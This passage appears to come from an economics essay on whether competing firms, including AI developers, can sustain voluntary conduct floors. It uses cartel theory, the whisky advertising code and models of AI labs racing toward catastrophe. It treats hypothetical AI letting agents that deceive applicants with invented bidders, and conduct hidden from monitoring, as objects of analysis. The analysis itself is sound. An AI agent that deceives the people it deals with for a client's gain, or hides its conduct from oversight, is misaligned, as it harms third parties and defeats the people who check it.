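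They still warn that their results can't prove causation, because garages choose where to open, but every check supports leniency as the explanation. They roughly estimate that about 39,000 of the cars that passed over the four years would have failed if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. Since a small share of cars produces most of the pollution, they assume each of these cars emits 20 times the average, and put the extra pollution at the equivalent of a million more cars on the road.

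Competition accounts for only part of the cheating. Earlier studies of the older tailpipe test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that fraud let through 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. A garage without rivals also has reasons to be lenient with an old car that will need repairs. The garages cheated despite supervision. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for every facility, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

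Drivers could see the leniency because they knew whether their car had passed, but the state mostly could not. An AI letting agent would be in much the same position, because landlords can see the rent but only the agent's records show how it arrived at that figure. Some of the drivers surely knew that somebody had cheated, but the landlord doesn't have to know.

A study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2023) found, by contrast, that competition in product markets deters corporate misconduct, and that firms under competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Both findings could hold if competition deters misconduct that customers dislike and encourages misconduct that they like, though neither study tested this. For emissions, at least, the evidence from carmakers resembles that from garages. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach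 Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes models, built on actual emissions data, that link fiercer competition to more cheating. Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran, so even a buyer who asked for the test results would have learned little about the car's emissions on the road.

### When it is harder, and when it is easier

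Restraint that buyers can't see is harder to sustain than a price agreement if dropping it gives them a benefit they can see. A firm that drops it then wins customers, and its rivals respond late and do it little harm. A ban on phantom bidders is a restraint of this kind. With the payoffs of case B, the ban holds only if firms are more patient than a price agreement requires and would discover a rival's breach within a few years.

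Restraint that buyers cannot see can be easier to sustain than a price agreement if the lax product works no better and the restraint costs almost nothing. Suppose the floor says that an agent must delete the bank statements of applicants whom the landlord turns down. No landlord gets a higher rent because Alder keeps them, so Alder can't win customers by breaking the rule, and deleting files costs little. Alder and Birch might keep this rule without thinking about each other, whereas two petrol stations need the threat of retaliation to keep their prices up. That would change if Alder or Birch found a profitable use for the bank statements.

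## Which firms break a standard first?

The firms in the examples so far had identical profits, so if one could keep the floor, they all could. Real competitors differ in size, costs and products, and a standard that suits most of them can fail if one of them breaks it.

### A threshold for each firm

Write Tᵢ, Rᵢ and Pᵢ for firm i's own profits when it undercuts alone, when everyone is restrained and when nobody is. The earlier derivation still works, and firm i keeps the floor if

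δ ≥ (Tᵢ − Rᵢ)/(Tᵢ − Pᵢ).

Suppose a start-up called Cedar joins Alder and Birch in case A, where the public or the state turns against a lax industry. Cedar's few landlords chose it for its low price and would stay through any scandal. For simplicity, the two large firms' profits are the same as before.

| | Alder and Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Undercuts alone | 13 | 6 |
| Everyone restrained | 10 | 2 |
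| Nobody restrained | 6 | 2 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.43 | 1 |

When its rivals respond, Cedar goes back to earning 2, the same as it would earn by complying. It has nothing to lose by undercutting, so it never complies, however patient it is. A floor that covers all three firms holds only if each firm's patience reaches its own threshold. If the firms are equally patient, their patience must reach the highest of the three thresholds, so the floor fails even though Alder and Birch are well above theirs.

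Cedar's threshold falls if it would earn less after the floor collapsed. The threshold is 0.8 if Cedar's profit would drop to 1, and 0.67 if it would drop to zero. The large firms could also make restraint more profitable for Cedar. With a discount factor of 0.91, Cedar would keep the floor if it earned about 2.4 a year under it instead of 2. Alder and Birch each gain 4 a year from the floor, so they could easily cover the difference, for instance by licensing software to Cedar cheaply. However, competition authorities may object to firms paying a rival for restraint.

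### Mavericks

Competition lawyers call a firm like Cedar a maverick. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, uses the word for a firm that holds prices down when the rest of the industry coordinates imperfectly. Here, the maverick is the firm with the highest threshold, and its choice decides whether the others can hold the standard.

The US merger guidelines have given mavericks special attention since 1992. *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020) quotes the guidelines' description of a maverick as a firm with "an incentive to take the lead in cutting price or other competitive conduct". The agencies rewrote the guidelines in 2023 and confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep that version, according to JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* The Department of Justice describes a maverick as a competitor that matters much more than its market share would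 indicate, so a maverick need not be large.

Baker proposed three ways to find the maverick, which Kwoka and colleagues summarise. The first is to see which firm starts price cuts or refuses to follow price rises. The second is to look for the firm whose troubles or windfalls affect the whole market most. The third is to check for features that make undercutting attractive, such as low costs, spare capacity, impatience or the ability to expand in secret. By the first test, OpenAI looks like the maverick on robots.txt, since it dropped its promise to comply before Google listed an agent on similar terms.

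Truth on the Market's *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020) rejects the idea of a maverick firm. It argues that every firm in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to be the maverick, and that an economist who assumes one firm is special only repeats that assumption in the conclusion. The first point is right about a game played once, but in a repeated game all firms can be tempted to break the standard while only some have enough to lose to keep to it. The second point is a fair warning, since calling Cedar a maverick explains nothing without saying which of its profits differ from Alder's and why.

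Kwoka and colleagues similarly object that not every industry has a maverick, though every industry has a lowest-cost firm. In their model, a large incumbent faces a small entrant with lower costs and limited capacity. The entrant can either sell all it can make and leave the rest of the market to the incumbent, or coordinate with the incumbent and take a share of their joint profit proportional to its output. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs the entrant 20 and the incumbent 40.

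| Entrant's capacity | Profit as a maverick | Profit from coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 238 | 167 |
| 10 | 450 | 367 |
| 20 | 800 | 867 |

The entrant switches to coordinating once its capacity passes about 17. While it is small, its sales barely lower the price and it keeps its whole cost advantage instead of sharing it with the incumbent, but as it grows, its own output pushes the price down more. A maverick may therefore be a firm at an early stage of growth. Cedar could similarly come to accept the floor as it gains customers, because a scandal about lying agents would then hurt it more.

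The other firms can also loosen a standard until the least willing of them will keep it. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) studies American beer, where Anheuser-Busch announced price rises and the other big domestic brewers tended to follow. In the paper's model, the leader can raise prices only as far as the least willing follower will go, and in 2007 that was Coors. After Coors combined with the brewer Miller, the new firm resembled the leader more closely, and the average markup above the competitive price rose from $1.20 to $1.80. The paper attributes about 50 cents of the increase to the merger. A common standard for AI companies could likewise settle at whatever the most reluctant large company would accept.

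### Capacity and cost

The first firm to break a standard is not always a small one. *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) analyzes firms that can each serve only a limited number of customers. Suppose three firms divide a market of 100 customers in proportion to capacity, and each customer is worth 1 a year at the agreed price. Either each firm can serve 40 customers, or one can serve 80 and the other two 20 each.

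| | Each of three equal firms | The largest of three unequal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 40 | 80 |
| Profit when all are restrained | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Profit from undercutting | 40 | 80 |
| Profit after restraint ends | 20 | 60 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Total capacity is 120 in both industries, but the unequal one needs a discount factor twice as high. A price war does little harm to the large firm because its rivals can serve only 40 customers between them, so the other 60 have to buy from it. Under these assumptions, the critical discount factor equals the largest firm's share of total capacity.

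For an AI company, capacity mostly means computing power. If Birch's computers are already busy, it can't threaten to take Alder's landlords, so Alder can lie with less risk. The same shortage would stop Birch from profiting from its own lies, since it couldn't serve the landlords it won.

A firm with lower costs gains more from undercutting its rival and loses less in the price war that follows. Suppose Alder and Birch split 100 customers at a price of 10, and each customer costs Alder 4 to serve and Birch 6. Alder earns 300 a year and would earn 600 in the year it undercut Birch. After that, it could still hold the whole market by charging just under 6, earning about 200 a year. Its critical discount factor is therefore 300/400, or 0.75. Birch earns 200 a year, could earn 400 once by undercutting, and would then earn nothing, so its critical discount factor is only 0.5.

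They can fix this by giving Alder more customers. With 60 for Alder and 40 for Birch, each firm's threshold is 0.6. With 70 for Alder, Birch's threshold is 0.7, and Birch becomes the firm more likely to cheat.

Minimum standards of conduct also add compliance costs. If checking an agent's messages costs every firm 1 unit a year regardless of size, it takes a tenth of Alder's profit and half of Cedar's. A rule whose cost grows with the number of customers would take more similar shares of their profits.

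### Is the best or the worst product the weak point?

Häckner (1994) and Symeonidis (1999) both studied two colluding sellers, one with a better product, and assumed that quality did not affect the cost of making each unit. Häckner found that the high-quality seller had the stronger reason to cheat, while Symeonidis found that the low-quality seller did.

Bos and Marini (2018), in *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation*, allowed any number of firms and let unit costs rise with quality. They assumed that the cartel keeps everyone's market share where competition had left it. If the cartel raises prices by d, and a firm's margin under ordinary competition is m, that firm's critical discount factor is

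(d/4)/(d/4 + m).

For a price rise of 4, a firm with a competitive margin of 1 needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while one with a margin of 9 needs only 0.1. So the seller with the thinnest margin breaks first. A firm with a thick margin also has a large market share in this model, so it loses more when the cartel fails. If unit costs are similar, the lowest-quality seller has the thinnest margin, as Symeonidis found. If a better product costs much more to make, a higher-quality seller can have the thinnest margin instead.

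Differences in cost can't explain Häckner's result, because he assumed there were none. He modelled customers differently from Symeonidis, but Bos and Marini report that their low-quality result also holds in a version of Häckner's model with more firms. The most likely remaining cause is how the cartel divides the gains, which was enough to change which firm cheats first in the cost example. Anyone predicting which AI company will break a floor would therefore need to know what each company gains from the floor, as well as whose model is best.

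If the large companies keep their current customers after a minimum standard is adopted, Bos and Marini's result suggests that the company with the thinnest margins would break it first. That company probably also has fewer honest ways to compete. In Anthropic's book-trading trial, a stronger model helped far more than ruthless instructions, but a company whose model is already behind may find it easier to change the instructions than to improve the model.

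### Firms that meet in several markets

Meeting in several markets can make restraint easier for firms, but *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows that it makes no difference when the firms and the markets are all alike. If two firms split two identical markets equally, cheating in both doubles what a firm can gain but also doubles what it can lose, so the critical discount factor remains 0.5.

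An agreement is easier to sustain when firms lead in different markets. Suppose each market yields a profit of 100 a year, with 70 going to the leader and 30 to the other firm. A firm that undercuts takes the whole 100 for one year and earns nothing afterwards. The smaller firm keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 0.7, so at 0.6 the agreement fails in each market separately. Now suppose Alder leads in one market and Birch in the other. Each earns 100 a year in total and could take 200 for one year, then nothing in either market, so the threshold for both markets together is 0.5.

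Airlines seem to do this in practice. The US Department of Justice found that major carriers answered a rival's fare change on one route by changing fares on others, according to *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement* (Baker 2021). The paper also cites a study that found this practice had raised fares on more than 1,000 routes.

Large AI developers meet in several markets, which would favour restraint between them. But neither Alder nor Birch could retaliate in another market against a start-up that sells only letting agents.

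### The player who is behind

A firm can also be the first to break a standard because it has fallen behind. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by recruiting 338 people online and pairing them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half.

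| Own choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

These are the payoffs for a single round. From the fifth round on, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. A player who won or tied could still lose everything they had earned to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

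The results supported neither of the two preregistered predictions. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

A nine-round race helps explain the first result. If both players choose Safe throughout, they tie and each gets 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once, while the other stays safe, wins by half a step and gets about 110 without a setback. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so the player still gets about 99 on average. Because a narrow lead wins such a large prize, a high maximum risk does little to deter a single unsafe choice. It does make choosing Unsafe throughout a bad idea, since two players who do so get only about 7 each on average.

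The clearest other pattern was imitation. If the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with nearly double the odds that the participant would play unsafe in the next round. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play.

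Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the patterns came from exploratory analysis and don't prove that one move caused the next. They also kept competition the same in every group, so they didn't test what happens when competitive pressure rises. In the experiment, the player who took the risk also bore the danger, whereas Alder's lies harm the flat-hunter. The imitation result is probably the most useful for a conduct floor, because it suggests that a single maverick's breach can spread to firms that would otherwise have held back.

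### Can the large firms hold a floor by themselves?

Alder and Birch can let Cedar lie to applicants and still keep the standard between themselves. Price cartels often operate alongside firms that don't join them. Bos and Marini's *Collusion in Quality-Segmented Markets* (2020) mentions a German cartel of premium coffee brands that competed with the cheaper house brands of Aldi and Lidl, and a French cartel in supermarket own-brand yogurt that did not include Danone.

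In this model, several firms sell a premium product and several others sell a standard one. If only the premium firms collude, the discount factor they need depends on how many of them there are, not on the standard firms. The standard firms do, however, affect how much the cartel can gain. Suppose the premium product is worth 10 to the customer who values it most and costs 2 to make, while the standard product is worth 4 to that customer and costs 0.4. The premium cartel charges 4.2. If the standard product improves until it is worth 8 at the same cost, the cartel can charge only 2.2, barely above its own cost.

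Outsiders also limited how far the big brewers could raise prices. Miller and colleagues estimate that if Anheuser-Busch's owner had bought the importer Modelo and kept its brands, the markup on domestic beer would have risen by another 40 cents. The Department of Justice approved the purchase in 2013 only after the American rights to those brands went to another company.

A conduct floor is more vulnerable than a price cartel because the large firms gain less from it. Suppose lax firms outside the agreement take x units of yearly profit from each large firm that keeps the floor, and a large firm that drops the floor wins those customers back. A large firm then earns 10 − x a year if it keeps the floor and still earns 13 if it undercuts the others. If all the large firms are lax, each still earns 6 in case A, or 9 in case B, where most of the harm falls on people outside the market. The critical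 discount factor is (3 + x)/7 in case A and (3 + x)/4 in case B.

| Yearly profit lost to the fringe | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.86 | Impossible |

With a discount factor of 0.91, two large firms can hold a floor that protects the industry from a public backlash (case A) until the fringe takes about a third of their profit. They abandon a floor that mainly protects people outside the industry (case B) once the fringe takes about 6 per cent, unless they value the floor for reasons other than profit.

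The table includes only lost customers. If the public can't tell Cedar's agents from Alder's, Cedar's lies also reduce the goodwill that Alder and Birch are paying to protect.

### Models that anyone can download

In AI, the fringe includes both the companies that publish downloadable models, such as Alibaba, and anyone who uses those models, whether a start-up, a large landlord or somebody working alone. Even if a publisher joined a floor and released only honest models, a user could retrain one to seek the highest rent it can get. Rivals can't threaten that user with lower profits next year if they don't know who it is. A publisher that gives its model away also earns little directly from the letting agents that others build on it, so it would lose little if the public turned against those agents.

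Whether this breaks a floor among the closed companies depends on how many customers would leave. In late 2026 the best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. A landlord who moves to a lax agent built on one of them gives up those months of progress and gains whatever extra rent its lies bring in. If the better model gets a higher rent than the dishonest one, the landlord stays with Alder and x is close to zero.

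The book-trading trial suggests the better model would win, though it tested ruthlessness rather than lying. The haggling experiment suggests the opposite, since training made even a small downloadable model a much tougher bargainer. But its opponent was an untrained copy of itself, so its advantage over a leading closed model could be much smaller.

The length of the lead also matters less for some tasks than for others. Letting a flat is routine work that a model from last spring can probably do well enough, so the closed companies' lead does little to protect a standard against phantom bidders. When a standard covers something only the newest models can do, such as finding certain software flaws, downloadable models can't compete until they catch up. The closed companies could hold that standard for a few months at a time, and would need a new one for each new ability.

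### Whisky on television

American distillers kept a voluntary standard of conduct for about half a century. In 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, their trade association adopted a rule against advertising spirits on the radio, and in 1948 it extended the rule to television. The rule protected children and others who had not chosen to see or hear whisky advertisements. It also protected the distillers from politicians who might have banned much more than broadcast advertising.

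The rule had several things in its favour. Nobody can run a television commercial in secret, so the detection lag was practically zero. The big broadcasters also refused liquor advertisements, so a distiller that wanted to cheat had few places to do it. The rule may also have saved the distillers money, as the ban on television advertising apparently did for tobacco companies.

But beer and wine makers were outside the rule and advertised on television throughout. They were the fringe in this case, though a much larger one than Cedar. Spirits sales had been declining since about 1980, and the growth of cable had given distillers more channels that might accept their advertisements.

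In June 1996, Seagram, one of the largest distillers, ran a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a local station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram argued that the industry's rule against broadcast advertising was unfair because a standard drink of spirits contains as much alcohol as a beer or a glass of wine. President Clinton publicly urged the industry to keep spirits off the air. The distillers' association did not punish Seagram, and in November it changed its code to let all members advertise on radio and television.

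The distillers seem to have started in case A and moved into case C, where restraint costs the industry money. While they feared new laws, a breach would have hurt them all. As that fear faded and beer and wine took more of their customers, it came to look more profitable for all of them to advertise than for all of them to abstain. By then no distiller had a reason to retaliate against Seagram, and how quickly the others changed the code suggests that several had wanted to change it for some time.

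Seagram was an established company with famous national brands, not a small newcomer, as mavericks are often pictured. A television campaign costs much the same for a large brand as for a small one, so Seagram had more to gain from one than a minor distiller did. It is therefore hard to predict from a firm's size whether it will break a standard without knowing what breaking it involves.

The four biggest broadcast networks kept refusing liquor commercials after the distillers changed their code. In December 2001, NBC broke with the others and accepted advertisements from the owner of Smirnoff vodka, but it dropped them in March 2002 after criticism from members of Congress and health groups. NBC had more to lose than the distillers because it earned far more from beer commercials than it could expect from liquor, and a fight in Congress over alcohol advertising would have put the beer money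 at risk.

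## What do models of competing AI developers show?

The distillers kept whisky off television for as long as they feared that a breach would lead to a new law restricting all of them. Economists who model AI companies have mostly studied a similar fear, that a race to build stronger systems will end in a disaster that ruins every company. In these models, companies show restraint by developing more slowly, not by keeping to a price or a rule about how to treat people. A lab that slows down falls behind its rivals, much as Birch loses landlords, but it also makes itself safer. Birch gets little or no such protection from being honest with flat-hunters, and how much of the theory applies to a conduct floor depends on this difference.

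### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model that later work builds on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0.

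Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n with n teams. The two balance when

s = µ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, so the team has less to lose by taking risks.

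Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can raise the danger. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team knows its own capability, and stays there if everyone knows everyone's. But the teams learn only how strong their rivals are, and they choose their safety level once, so none can respond to a rival that cuts corners. The result is therefore a weak argument against letting rivals watch each other.

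*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

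### When can two firms hold back together?

Firms in those models have no way to reward each other for restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) adds one by letting two firms observe each other and change speed at any moment. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g, which is below a firm's top speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, but only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

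A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate β when its rival does, with α larger than β. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that α is 40 per cent a year and β is 30 per cent, that safety advances at half of full speed, that firms discount the future at 20 per cent a year, and that the risk is constant above the threshold.

If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by 10 per cent a year until a disaster occurs. If both keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5 per cent a year without risk. Pacing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.05), or about 6.7, times current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.20 − 0.10 + λ) times current yearly profit, where λ is the yearly risk of disaster. Pacing is worth more to both firms when λ exceeds 5 per cent.

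Now suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader waits at the threshold, it avoids the risk until the rival catches up, but it gives up 20 percentage points of its own growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so the leader gains by slowing down alone only if λ exceeds 20 per cent.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
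| Below 5 per cent, or (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 5 to 20 per cent | Racing and pacing |
| Above 20 per cent, or (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

The top row is another form of case C, since both firms are better off if neither holds back. In the middle row, the same two firms facing the same danger may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Two chief executives have described something like this. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, that in January Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that.

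Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advances at 0.8 of full speed, the boundaries fall to 2 and 8 per cent. A higher risk also favours pacing, and patience does too when the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later years of a race.

Firms that have already run far ahead of safety may be unable to pace. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, racing is worth 5 times current profit. To return to the safe path, the firms would have to pause until safety caught up, with no growth and continuing risk. The pause is worthwhile if it lasts less than about 2.3 years. If it would last longer, they keep racing, although both would have preferred to pace from the start.

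### What changes when progress is hidden

In this model, a firm gains no temporary advantage by undercutting, because its rival responds at once. Pacing can therefore last if it leaves each firm at least as well off as it would be if both raced. The earlier formula for detection lags gives the same condition when the lag is zero.

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than on sale, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a fixed lag before new capability becomes visible. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't erase by racing later. With the numbers above, the longest lag at which pacing still holds depends on the risk.

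| Yearly risk above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 5 months |
| 8 per cent | 16 months |
| 10 per cent | 28 months |
| 15 per cent | About 6 years |

Pacing holds at any lag if the risk is above 20 per cent, and at no lag if it is below 5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

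More transparency doesn't always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm can't resume development once it stops. Each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and suspects that the rival may never stop. Each would like to stop second. A shorter delay makes firms more willing to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so at intermediate levels of trust, shortening it slightly can eliminate the outcome in which both stop immediately. Shortening it much more restores that outcome. If trust is low enough, the firms keep developing until disaster occurs.

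The lag that an agreement can tolerate may also shrink over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that resumed two years later would need under 6. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter this costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months.

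### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and finishing a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of winning it by 2.5.

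| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Same, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1 per cent | 37 months | 33 per cent |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 per cent | 55 months | 12 per cent |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06 per cent | 69 months | 6 per cent |

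To see why the rows differ, suppose a lab could finish a month later and so make a catastrophe less likely. Under a common rule, the labs accept the delay if it cuts the danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is what a month's wait costs them in interest. (Gan measures danger as risk added up over the whole period.) A racing lab demands 8.3 points, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the danger it creates, since the other labs bear the rest, and this triples the 0.25 to 0.75. The contest adds 7.5, because a month's delay improves the rivals' odds of winning the prize. With N labs, an interest rate r, a contest strength κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, the hurdle is

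Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

In Gan's model, the contest seems to account for most of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on whether it is removed before or after labs have to count all the danger they add. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. Removing it second closes only 39 per cent. The average over both orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces reinforce each other: a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that danger.

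Both forces grow with the number of labs. Two racing labs would devote 11 per cent of their computing power to capability and take about 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs would devote 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 per cent chance of catastrophe. In these calculations, adding labs does not change the total danger at any given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the overall risk still rises in Gan's examples.

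One lab's restraint achieves little. If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if all three adopt it. The other two can still cause the catastrophe, and they reduce their pace only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would have fallen to about 61 per cent even if they had not slowed down, so their response accounts for only about 4 points of the fall. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and find that rivals slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is less. With four labs, the threshold is eight times.

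Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last, and that the White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit each lab's pace, would not slow the race. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow it, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's research would endanger all of them equally. Real open releases are late and incomplete, so they fall well short of that standard.

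Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose to spend exactly 50 per cent of their computing power this way. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race that hard, but not whether they do. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on the same inputs. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65 to 44 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, no contest strength makes labs choose to spend half their computing power this way. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 per cent, but the surveys didn't ask about a race at full speed, so the figures aren't quite comparable.

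The ranking of the outcomes is more reliable than the exact numbers, since Gan gets the same ranking with takeoff periods of 18 and 36 months. But nobody has tested these models on real companies. The closest test is the laboratory race described earlier, in which falling behind was only weakly linked to taking risks. When Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, the AI models followed no common strategy.

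### When outsiders bear the harm

In all of these models, firms hold back only because a disaster would take away their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the losses of others. With a phantom bidder, the applicant pays and the firms may lose nothing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly distinguishes accidents that hurt the person who causes them, who always has some reason to take care, from accidents that hurt only third parties.

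Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows how quickly precautions can disappear. Suppose that a disaster destroys only a fraction h of what the teams would have earned, and that outsiders bear the rest. The same balancing gives

s = µ/(en) − (1 − h)/h.

If two teams would choose a safety level of 0.5 when they bear the whole loss, they choose 0.25 when they bear four-fifths of it. They take no precautions when they bear two-thirds or less.

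In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a scandal over lying agents could serve as the disaster. If it had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and cost both firms a fifth of all their later profits, its average cost would equal that of a 2 per cent yearly risk of losing everything. The firms need a 5 per cent risk to sustain joint restraint, so the scandal would have to destroy half of their later profits. Case A assumes a public reaction that costs the firms nearly that much, 4 units out of 10, but in case B they lose only 1.

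Gan's common rule would also fail to restrain the labs if they bore none of the harm from a catastrophe. The rule is whichever one earns the labs the most in total, and in that case it would be to go as fast as possible. So a standard that companies choose together in their own interest will protect outsiders only as far as the companies share in the harm. To protect outsiders further, someone who represents them would have to help set the standard.

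The contest for customers doesn't depend on a shared danger, so it applies fully to letting. The results on hidden conduct also apply, and they matter more in letting because the tolerable lag is shortest when firms have little at stake themselves. One firm's restraint does more good in letting than in Gan's race. If Birch refuses to invent bidders, the applicants its agents deal with are safe from that lie even if Alder's agents go on lying. In Gan's race, a lab that slows down alone leaves everyone, including itself, exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

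Even enormous shared losses can fail to restrain firms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2025), two players race to deploy an AI that gives nearly everything to whoever is first. If it goes wrong, both lose the same amount, whoever went first. The loss therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second, and its size has no effect on when the players deploy. Fudenberg and Koh find that more danger favours restraint, because their firms can prevent the disaster by holding back together, while Tan's players expect the rival to deploy anyway. Similarly, the threat of a public backlash against all AI agents restrains Alder only if Alder thinks its own honesty will help to prevent the backlash.

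Tan finds that private liability, a cost borne only by the player that deploys the failed system, doesn't cancel out. With everyday harms, it can even make competition benefit the public. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Each accident costs the agency money through penalties or a damaged reputation. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so competition generally makes agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't collect the full benefit.

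This works only because the business pays for its accidents. If an agent's lie to an applicant costs the landlord and Alder nothing, a more honest agent saves them nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that liability depends on a record linking an agent's decisions to its actions, because without one nobody can tell who caused the harm.

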